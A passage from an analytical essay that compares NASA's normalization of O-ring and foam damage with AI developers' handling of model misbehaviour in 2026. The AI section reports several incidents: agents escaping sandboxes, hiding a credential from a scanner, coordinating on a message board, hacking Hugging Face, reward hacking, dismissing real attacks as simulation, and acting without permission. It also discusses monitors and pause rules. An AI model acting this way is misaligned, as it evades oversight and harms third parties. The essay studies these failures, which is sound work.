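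The order in which the evidence arrived made this easier. Several flights without O-ring damage often followed one with damage, so the latest correction seemed to have worked. Vaughan called this a mixed signal. The cold before flight 51-C was a weak signal, because engineers did not expect such weather to return, and Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol remembered "no scramble to get temperature data". By mid-1985 erosion was common enough to be a routine signal. Engineers knew the higher leak-check pressure made erosion more likely, so finding it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

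An anomaly was also unremarkable in itself, because the Shuttle was a new kind of vehicle and each one came back with damage that engineers had to analyze before it could fly again. "The Acceptable Risk Process", a 1981 NASA document, stated that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and that they had to judge that risk before each flight.

Vaughan's sequence closely matches the reviews of 1984, when Marshall first called erosion acceptable. It fits 1985 less well, because the erosion on 51-B was nearly twice the maximum that Thiokol had first calculated and can hardly have looked like confirmation. Vaughan also wrote that the engineers shared a belief in the backup ring. But Leon Ray and John Miller at Marshall had disputed that belief since the 1970s, NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup in 1982, and the August 1985 briefing in Washington warned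 that it might not seal.

She answers that engineers with deep concerns, including those who later opposed the launch, still came to the formal reviews and recommended flying. Thiokol's engineers did do this, and Boisjoly testified that he had found a basis for comfort in the bench tests. So the official decision had become routine even among people who no longer fully believed the reasons for it. That is more worrying than a shared mistake, because a private survey of the engineers in late 1985 might have revealed the danger when the reviews did not.

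### Schedule, proof and structural secrecy

Vaughan attributed this routine to NASA's dependence on Congress. During the Apollo program, Congress had paid for almost anything NASA wanted. NASA won approval for the Shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites and experiments on a regular schedule. This depended on a launch rate that the Shuttle never achieved. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the Shuttle operational, which meant that testing was supposedly over.

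NASA's engineers still had to support any recommendation with rigorous numbers, as they had under Apollo. Because of the schedule, they could not delay launches to find out why the joint behaved as it did as long as the existing numbers showed that it was safe to fly. An engineer with a bad feeling about the joint needed data to stop a flight, but getting the data would have taken time away from flying.

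Cost had already limited what engineers knew. George Hardy, once Marshall's booster manager, later said that NASA had tested the solid motor too little and too mildly compared with the Saturn rockets of the 1960s. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall had moved from testing parts to testing whole systems to save money in the short term. Hardy thought this had locked NASA into one joint design. His recollection supports Vaughan's view that production pressure had much of its effect years before anyone argued about a particular launch.

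It also shaped the last argument in less obvious ways. Thiokol's engineers chose when the evening conference would start. They knew that if they settled the matter before crews started filling the External Tank at 12:30 a.m., NASA could avoid the expense of draining it. To meet this deadline they divided up the charts, and some wrote the final recommendation without seeing the data that others were still preparing. They ended up proposing a limit of 53 °F alongside data on rings that had sealed at 30 °F.

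Vaughan's other main idea, structural secrecy, explains why nobody higher up intervened. *System Effects* defines it as the way an organization's structure, and people's dependence on others for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, even if nobody conceals anything. Officials at each level of the Flight Readiness Review relied on the analysis of the people below them, and briefings had to be shorter at each successive level. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan 2024) adds that engineers fixed whatever faults a review found before they moved up to the next one. Although the reviews were meant to be adversarial, the original judgment reached the top with more support than it had started with.

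After 51-C, for example, Thiokol's finding about cold had dropped out of the reviews by the time they reached Headquarters. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, could have left it out simply because he thought it unimportant.

Structural secrecy is a weaker explanation of what happened after the conference with Thiokol. Rules about which issues belonged at which level of management may explain why Stanley Reinartz thought he didn't need to tell the program manager about the dispute, but he could still have done so.

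The structure did mislead the people on the call, who were in three places and could not see each other. According to Vaughan, the engineers in Utah never learned that many people elsewhere agreed with them, or that during Thiokol's private discussion the top decision-maker at Marshall was making a list of people to call to cancel the launch.

### Did the managers gamble?

Vaughan concluded that the disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct". This contradicts the popular account, in which managers knew they might kill the crew and launched anyway to keep the schedule. She pointed out that managers who feared a disaster could have waited a few hours for a second launch opportunity that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 °F. She also rejected the rumor that NASA wanted the crew in orbit for a link-up with President Reagan's State of the Union address. NASA did not allow outside communication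 with a crew during its first 48 hours in space.

Allan McDonald of Thiokol recalled hearing that NASA had already ruled out an afternoon launch, which weakens that part of her argument. But her reasoning still applies to a delay of a day or two, which nothing prevented. The managers could have avoided the cold fairly easily and did not, which suggests that they did not expect the joint to fail. It also makes their refusal to wait harder to excuse.

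Vaughan also found that the engineers were more divided than the hearings suggested. She wrote that some favored launching, but only those who had opposed it were called to testify. She also wrote that all but two participants thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade the managers. Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favor of the launch during Thiokol's private discussion. Both accounts can be right if the supporters worked at Marshall or kept silent.

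Vaughan goes too far in writing that from 1977 onward NASA's managers "abided by every NASA launch decision rule". Mulloy's reading of the rules on the night before the launch was defensible. But in 1985 he repeatedly waived a launch constraint that Level II never heard about, on weaker grounds than Marshall's own guidelines allowed. Her claim is true only if the requirements for launch constraints don't count as launch decision rules. A safer claim is that the managers believed they were following the rules.

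*The Challenger Accident*, NASA's own history, also defends the sincerity of Marshall's staff. It criticizes writers who treated the Commission's findings as a story of near-crimes, and presents the staff's view that they had studied the joint carefully and found it safe. It then concludes that because they did not think the joint hazardous, they could not have prevented the accident. This does not follow, since they could have waited for warmer weather because they were unsure or because the contractor's engineers asked them to.

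A person can sincerely believe that something is safe and still be at fault for not checking, or for dismissing someone who has checked, so people who hold individuals responsible do not have to show that anyone knowingly gambled. Boisjoly and McDonald's testimony about how Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice and how Marshall demanded proof of danger supports a charge of negligence. Vaughan's evidence is much weaker against that charge than against the charge of a deliberate gamble, which it answers strongly.

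Her reply is mostly about remedies. In *System Effects* she noted that after Challenger the managers blamed for the decision transferred or retired early, while the conditions they had worked under largely remained. She did not excuse everyone. She thought NASA's leaders, Congress and the White House had set goals without providing the money to meet them, and had escaped attention for it. But the fact that removing the managers was not enough does not show that they were blameless.

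### Were the engineers poorly trained?

Lighthall (1991), in *Launching the Space Shuttle Challenger*, blamed a weakness in the engineering profession more than any person or organization. He examined the testimony and the data tables available at the time and found flawed reasoning on both sides of the launch argument. In his view, neither the engineers nor the managers had been taught to analyze such data statistically.

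This fits awkwardly with Vaughan's picture of an agency that trusted only numbers, but the two can be combined. When Marshall asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, someone trained in statistics might have looked at the record of earlier flights, which held part of an answer. Instead, the engineers had to defend an argument from experience to people who thought only measurements counted.

Training would not have solved everything, since the engineers lacked most of the launch temperatures and had to persuade managers who were not used to probabilities. Seventeen years later, when the Columbia investigators asked NASA for trend data on its anomalies, they were surprised by how long NASA took to assemble them. By then NASA had had plenty of time to hire or train people who could do this work, so the problem was at least partly organizational.

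### The new joint

The Shuttle did not fly again until September 1988, 32 months after the accident. By then NASA and Thiokol had redesigned the field joint to address each cause of the failure separately. The tang now had the capture feature that Marshall's engineers had discussed before the accident, a metal lip that greatly limited how far the gap could open. The tang also carried a third O-ring.

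Engineers replaced the putty with a flap of rubber insulation that gas pressure pushed closed, and they added electric heaters around the joint to keep the O-rings warm. They could make these changes because the investigation had explained how the seal worked. The Shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident. The next one, the loss of Columbia, was not caused by a booster joint.

### Foam

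Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the External Tank and hit the front edge of the left wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff. The impact made a hole that let in the heat of re-entry.

NASA had known about falling foam since the first Shuttle flights. The original design did not allow for it, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that foam might have come off on every mission. On about 10 percent of the flights with usable images, it had come from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that held the orbiter to the tank. Pieces often damaged the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat. NASA expected to replace tiles after each flight and had budgeted for it before the first launch, so foam damage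 looked like a routine maintenance issue.

In October 2002, on flight STS-112, a large piece of foam from a bipod ramp struck one of the boosters. NASA had classified each earlier loss of this kind as an in-flight anomaly, but this time managers recorded a less serious "action" item. They set its deadline for after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

Engineers at several NASA centers saw the strike on Columbia in launch footage the next day and quickly began to study it. They asked the Defense Department for images of the wing, but Shuttle managers canceled a request from Kennedy Space Center and apologized that it had not gone through the proper channels. The managers asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the images but did not say how, and the engineers could not show that the wing was in danger without first seeing it.

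Without images, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. The strike was 400 times outside the model's validated limits. Boeing contractors ran the model and described the results as uncertain, but the manager who passed the results on thought they were rigorous, and his verbal summary did not mention the uncertainties. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, repeatedly described foam as a maintenance issue. When she asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers who still wanted images said nothing.

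Much of this resembles the argument over Challenger. In both cases, managers compared a new event with decisions they had already made, and asked engineers to prove danger with evidence the engineers did not have. They were also reassured by calculations that did not apply, since Thiokol's erosion limit was valid only for rings that had sealed and Crater only for far less severe impacts.

The cases also differed, as the Board recognized:

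| | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| First acceptance of damage | After the second flight, in 1981 | Before the first flight, as expected wear on the tiles |
| Engineers' earlier warnings | Memos from 1977 onward | The Board found no similar paper trail |
| Last major warning | Flight 51-C, a year before the accident | STS-112, about three months before Columbia's launch |
| Time to act on the final concern | Less than a day before launch | About two weeks, with the crew in orbit |
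| Who knew of the final concern | Mainly the 34 people on one conference call | Engineers and managers at several centers |
| Safety staff | Absent from the final discussion | Present, but mostly listened and agreed |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the 1986 recommendations, which called for better reporting and a stronger safety organization. News of the foam strike spread much more widely than news of Thiokol's objection, and safety staff attended the meetings, but neither changed the outcome. This supports the House committee's 1986 argument that reporting a problem does little good if everyone who receives the report misinterprets it in the same way. In 2003, though, some information still failed to reach managers intact.

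### The echo and who described it

Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. The Board agreed and devoted a chapter to the similarities. It concluded that the organizational causes of the first accident had not been corrected, and that without changes NASA would have another accident. It compared the engineers' experience base to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design.

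This chapter agrees with Vaughan's theory but should not count as independent confirmation of it. She worked on the Board's staff and, according to NASA (2006), a collection of essays on the history of spaceflight, largely wrote the chapter. It uses her categories and cites her book. It also repeats her objection to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, that a player knows the gun may go off, whereas NASA's managers did not think they were risking lives. The Board's members did endorse the chapter, and the facts about the foam do not depend on her.

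The chapter also makes the two histories look more alike than they were. It describes NASA as first raising the booster joint to Criticality 1 and later demoting it to 1R, just as managers later downgraded the foam. The official change, in 1982, was from 1R to 1. NASA formally acknowledged the greater danger from the O-rings and waived its own rule to keep flying, which is harder to describe as a gradual loss of concern.

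Another essay in the NASA collection, by the historian of technology Alexander Brown, puts more weight on engineering itself. Brown compared the two Shuttle accidents with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 and saw a growing separation between managers and engineers. He also observed that investigators put management decisions in their historical context but did not do the same for engineering. By 2003 engineers relied on computer models whose workings they could no longer see. Brown thought this was why those using Crater did not recognize its limits, which would make Columbia partly a failure of understanding too.

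The Board said that individuals "always must assume responsibility for their actions", even when the system is also at fault. It criticized the Flight Readiness Review for requiring so many people to sign each decision that, in effect, nobody was accountable. This gives some support to those who wanted particular people held to account after Challenger. An organization can make it easy to avoid responsibility, and fixing that means giving specific people the duty to stop a launch.

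### A repaired joint and a repeated pattern

The evidence that the pattern returned comes from how NASA handled the foam before and during Columbia's last flight, rather than from the loss itself. That flight was the Shuttle's 113th. If every flight had carried a 1 in 100 risk, the figure that working engineers gave Feynman, the chance of at least two losses in 113 flights would have been about 31 percent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. So even a well-run agency could have lost two vehicles this dangerous.

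That evidence is fairly strong. NASA had corrected the joint, replaced many of the people and rewritten its procedures, but it again accepted damage that the design did not allow, on the grounds that earlier vehicles had survived it. Engineers now understood the O-rings well, which could prevent the same failure from recurring but did not protect against a different fault in a different part. Preventing new failures requires a way of responding to unexplained damage.

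The reforms after Challenger were supposed to provide this. NASA created a safety office at Headquarters, let engineers attend every stage of the readiness reviews, brought astronauts into management and set up systems to record trends. According to Vaughan, the safety office never received the direct authority the Commission had asked for. Each center kept its own safety staff, and the programs they were checking paid for them. Later budget cuts and a shift of work to contractors undid other changes.

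One reform even had the opposite of its intended effect. NASA had started sorting anomalies into "in-family", meaning within past experience, and "out-of-family", so that new kinds of problem would get more attention. It classed foam strikes as in-family, and they got less attention. Marshall had judged O-ring erosion in much the same way in 1985, before NASA had a formal category for it.

But NASA did not accept every anomaly. It halted flights, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracks in a support assembly, because these could obviously lead to the loss of a vehicle. Vaughan's theory accounts for this, since she argued that people normalize ambiguous problems and act on clear ones. The theory is much less useful for deciding which ambiguous problem to worry about. Researchers have studied O-rings and foam so closely because both ended in disaster. Nobody has shown how many other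 accepted anomalies on the Shuttle were harmless, so we cannot tell how often acceptance was the wrong decision.

Vaughan later tried to address part of this difficulty by studying an organization that mostly succeeds. In her 2024 article she compared NASA with American air traffic control, which has also suffered from tight budgets, deadlines and staff shortages. Its controllers work close together, argue openly and adapt national rules to local conditions. Since the 1990s they have also had a legal right to help design new equipment. When managers merged radar facilities near Boston in 2004, controllers could not hear each other in the large new room, and those from the smaller facility struggled with Boston's busier airspace. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room and redivided the airspace, and Boston later became the model for other mergers.

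The comparison makes it less likely that tight budgets alone caused the Shuttle accidents. It cannot show that open argument would have prevented them, because the work is so different. Airliners are standardized, as Vaughan pointed out, while the Shuttle was experimental. Controllers also usually discover a misjudgment within minutes, but Marshall's engineers had only a few flights a year to learn from, and nearly all of those flights returned safely.

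## Anomalies in AI models and what their developers did about them

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He applied Vaughan's term to a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. He was especially concerned about agents, models that can act by themselves, for example by running commands or sending messages.

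### A warning about trust

Rehberger regarded language models as unreliable parts of a system. A model does not consistently follow instructions, and an attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will read (prompt injection). Companies still let models take actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time the companies relax or drop human checks. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

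In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a response on his blog, Simon Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm and made headlines.

Managers who trusted the O-rings because earlier flights had returned safely made a similar mistake. A clean record is even weaker evidence that a system is safe from attack, because an attacker can wait until the system is worth attacking. A year without a successful attack may mean that the defenses work, or only that nobody has tried hard to break them.

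The comparison with Challenger is also looser because Willison described organizations that ignore safety protocols or relax their standards without anything going wrong, whereas Vaughan thought NASA's engineers had mostly followed procedure. Finding normalization in her sense requires records of what a company expected a model to do, what its staff saw instead, and how they decided the difference was acceptable.

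Rehberger was also writing about security. He described the danger of trusting a model too much, where the harmful intent often comes from an outsider. But a misaligned model pursues something its developers did not want even when nobody is attacking it. In the main incidents of 2026, models misbehaved without an attacker, and their developers published enough to show roughly what staff saw and did.

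### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, and OpenAI's tests suited that behavior. The new model often kept trying. In one case it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computer, and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and later used it. In another case the model got around a security scanner that had blocked it, and wrote openly that it was doing so.

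OpenAI paused access. Its staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. They also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can halt a session, and the user decides whether to continue. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

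OpenAI stopped after failures that had done little harm, changed both the model and the monitoring, and tested the changes before restarting. This was a much better response than NASA's to the first burned O-ring in 1981, which nobody raised at the next flight's readiness reviews.

The test was weaker evidence because it repeated situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so it could not show how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledged that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior. Some of the "low-severity" misses also do not sound trivial. In one, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and only a time-out prevented this. The damage would have been confined to one machine, so the rating may be fair, but OpenAI did not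 publish the severity scale it used.

### Signs before the July attack

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff found evidence linking other OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet.

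An internal research model carried out most of the attack. It was probably not the long-running model, because OpenAI began training the research model only in May and June, around the time the company announced a mathematical result by the long-running model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company's first description of it as an "even more capable" pre-release model. In August, OpenAI called it a prototype it had never intended to release.

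The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note for other agents in a shared software service, which grew into a message board | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet despite the restrictions | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
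| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | Traced a security alert to the evaluation and its message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, removed the agents' access and began a rebuild |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
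| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not yet know of the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated a new alert, stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face |

In early July the responders treated the problem as a security fault in one piece of software. They found a real vulnerability, fixed it and reported it to the software's maker. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way out, because the fix did not address their tendency to look for one. Marshall had done something similar in 1985, when it responded to the failed seal on flight 51-B with a stronger leak check, although the failure had also cast doubt on its erosion limit.

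The company wrote that the leaders handling the July repair did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But one of its teams had seen the board in use in late May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. The information did not reach the people who needed it, which resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy more than a group persuading itself that a danger is acceptable.

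The advice on 27 June comes closer to acceptance, because people who knew that agents were misusing a shared service let the run continue. They may have thought the behavior was harmless, or expected a model taking a hacking test to act oddly. In August OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded much of this in two documents released on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

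There is no sign that anyone formally raised a limit to allow the agents' behavior. OpenAI seems to have lacked a clear limit, since its August plan was to define which kinds of misbehavior require escalation and who may stop or restart the work. NASA's rules required Mulloy to waive the launch constraint for each flight. Without such a rule, staff can let work continue without recording an exception, which makes the decision harder for others to notice.

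### A familiar kind of cheating

The best evidence for normalization at OpenAI concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, can reinforce such shortcuts. OpenAI described reward hacking as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier models, and said it had fixed the vast majority of cases it had seen. It also pointed out that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut.

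Staff who regard cheating as routine may not notice when it becomes more serious. After the attack, OpenAI searched old training records and found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one case an agent broke into the place where a hidden program was stored, copied the program and received a reward for reproducing it. NASA's managers had likewise regarded foam strikes as a maintenance matter, which made it easier to dismiss a more dangerous strike.

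The managers who assessed the foam strikes knew about the earlier strikes they were comparing, whereas OpenAI found the rising trend only in hindsight, although it already had the records. OpenAI's case is closer to the Commission's complaint that nobody had compared O-ring damage with temperature.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have given warning. Before July, they read the reasoning that models write out as they work. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the attack came. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for these behaviors after learning of the attack.

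### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to work with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in examining the agents' behavior. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

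Impossible tasks were an important cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but those made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The designers had not meant to include impossible tasks. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept working and turned to less and less acceptable methods.

The two investigations emphasized different motives for the attack. OpenAI's technical report described it mainly as an attempt to steal solutions, while METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would score them. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task, but they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. OpenAI's public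 summary also includes this point.

OpenAI could protect itself by keeping the answers out of reach if the agents were only looking for answers. But if they were trying to defeat whatever check they expected, they might attack the added safeguards instead.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or wrong, and joined it anyway. One stopped because of these doubts, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Others refused to take part. Accepting instructions from an unauthorized source is the weakness that prompt injection exploits, so Rehberger's concern partly applies here even though no human attacker was involved.

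METR's work is a valuable check on what OpenAI says about the agents, but a limited one on what OpenAI says about itself. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information, though METR said that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The agreed scope excluded the agents' training, the warnings before late June and OpenAI's response. The Presidential Commission questioned Mulloy and Boisjoly in public hearings, whereas the published account of what OpenAI staff decided on 27 June comes from OpenAI.

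### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, shut down nearly all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and stopped all training of the model two days later. In August it also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on the 18th in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios.

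These halts are evidence against the comparison with NASA, which kept flying through four years of O-ring damage. But they came after the agents had broken into another company, and NASA also stopped flying for 32 months after it lost Challenger. An organization that has come to accept warning signs can still stop after an accident, so halts before serious harm are better evidence that an organization has not come to accept them.

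Besides its pause with the long-running model, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company also contained the incident.

Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that the models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. Searching for new flaws was a more demanding test than replaying old failures.

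Other facts in the same report are less reassuring. The September escape happened after OpenAI announced tighter controls in August. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The company had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Many of those incidents may have been minor, but with so many, it is hard to treat the July attack as an isolated event.

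OpenAI's most promising change was to the burden of proof. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes doubt a reason to stop, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch every gap in the data counted in favor of flying. The rule will fail if the monitor does not raise the alert, or if most alerts are false and staff learn to dismiss them quickly.

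### Anthropic's late discovery

Anthropic learned of breaches by its own Claude models when it reviewed old records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and let the models reach the internet. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had removed its models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

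A letter from the office of US Representative Casar gives dates from Anthropic's reply to an earlier inquiry. The first breach happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Casar's office argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, though the company then searched its records and published what it found.

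Nobody at Anthropic appears to have seen these breaches and accepted them, so they are poor examples of normalization. They suggest that Anthropic failed to look for them. The Commission made a similar criticism of NASA's safety staff, who never assembled the record of O-ring damage.

According to the letter, in one of the incidents Claude Mythos 5 correctly recognized that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. It is hard to divide the blame between the test and the model, because a misconfigured network explains how the model got out but not why it dismissed the possibility that the attack was real.

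On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its evaluations. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured network could not explain them.

Anthropic later broadened its account of the problem and wrote that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It added tests aimed at the behavior, including a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic was quicker to accept that the fault lay partly in its models than Marshall had been to look beyond a single defective ring on 51-B.

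Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described the terms on which testing restarted: tighter containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and the temporary transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR.

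In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A company growing used to warning signs would be more likely to leave the rating alone or reduce it. But the terms are vague, and an organization can accept a higher rating as easily as a lower one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to another disclosure in the report. For 11 months, ending in April 2026, Anthropic had not applied the filters that block help with biological weapons to contractors' conversations with its models. That lapse concerned possible misuse by people, but as with OpenAI's missing monitors, a company had left part of its own work outside a safeguard it had built.

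Other companies' models have behaved similarly. Axios reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major developers, and it wanted companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot", whereas Mulloy had described the eroded rings as within NASA's experience.

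### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had changed one of its own limits before any of these incidents came to light. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A revision in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had made the change to avoid slowing development. The exception suggests the reasoning was that a company without a lead would slow only itself by stopping.

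The new policy relies more on public plans. Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it expected AI capabilities to improve rapidly and would have to improve its preparedness quickly to match. The roadmap set goals for security, safeguards, alignment and government policy, partly to help the company's departments coordinate.

The revision resembles a moved limit, because a condition that would once have required a pause no longer always does. But Anthropic publicly changed in advance what it would do about inadequate safeguards, rather than arguing that a particular anomaly had turned out to be harmless, as reviewers did with O-ring damage. The revision is closer to NASA's 1983 waiver of its own rule on backups.

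Anthropic's summer pause shows that the company will sometimes stop work without a binding pledge. OpenAI, its main rival, had also paused some of its training that summer, so the pause does not show what Anthropic would do if stopping meant falling behind.

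## How far the comparison between O-rings and AI models holds

The engineers who designed the booster joint expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings, so a scorched ring was plainly a departure from the design. AI developers also publish their expectations. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, including whose instructions it should follow when they conflict. But people can disagree about whether a particular action departs from these documents.

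OpenAI's long-running model was following a second set of instructions when it posted its results publicly instead of on the internal chat. According to OpenAI, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the contest's instructions told entrants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Taken alone, posting there might be a mistake about which instruction took priority, which a specification can settle. But the model also broke out of its sandbox to reach GitHub, which anyone can recognize as a violation without interpreting a document.

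The closest equivalent to "no hot gas on the rings" for an AI model is a technical boundary, such as a ban on internet access. Much of what developers want from a model, such as honesty about its own work, has no such boundary, so staff have to judge how serious each lapse is. Marshall had to write down a number to accept erosion, 0.090 inches, which Feynman could later attack, whereas a company can come to accept worse behavior by reading its specification more loosely.

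Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) that developers should count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. Under a similar rule, NASA would have counted O-ring erosion in the boosters as a failure even when the joint held, which the House committee thought it should have done.

Evidence of damage was also easier to preserve on a booster, because workers could open the joint and measure the ring. People investigating a model depend on records of what it did, and the model can sometimes make its actions harder to recognize. To get past the security scanner, the long-running model split an access credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran. It was open about this, but developers can't rely on a model to be open. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended tamper-proof storage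 for records of agents' actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Causes and repairs

By 1982, Marshall understood joint rotation well enough to have a remedy, the metal lip. Some model failures are also understood well enough to suggest a remedy. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and reported that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI didn't need a complete theory of the model to do this, just as engineers could have added the lip without knowing that putty might delay the pressure.

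Reward hacking also has a known general cause, which is that training can reward shortcuts. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend cleaning up the training data and penalizing models that exploit their test environments. It is much harder to explain why a particular model took a particular action, partly because developers have no design drawings like those Thiokol's engineers had of the joint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers set the conditions in which a model grows, but its internal mechanisms emerge without anyone designing them.

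A repair to a model may not last as well as a metal lip, either. OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 strengthening its safeguards, but its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI canceled the new model's release in September because of those results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz that it was more deceptive about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

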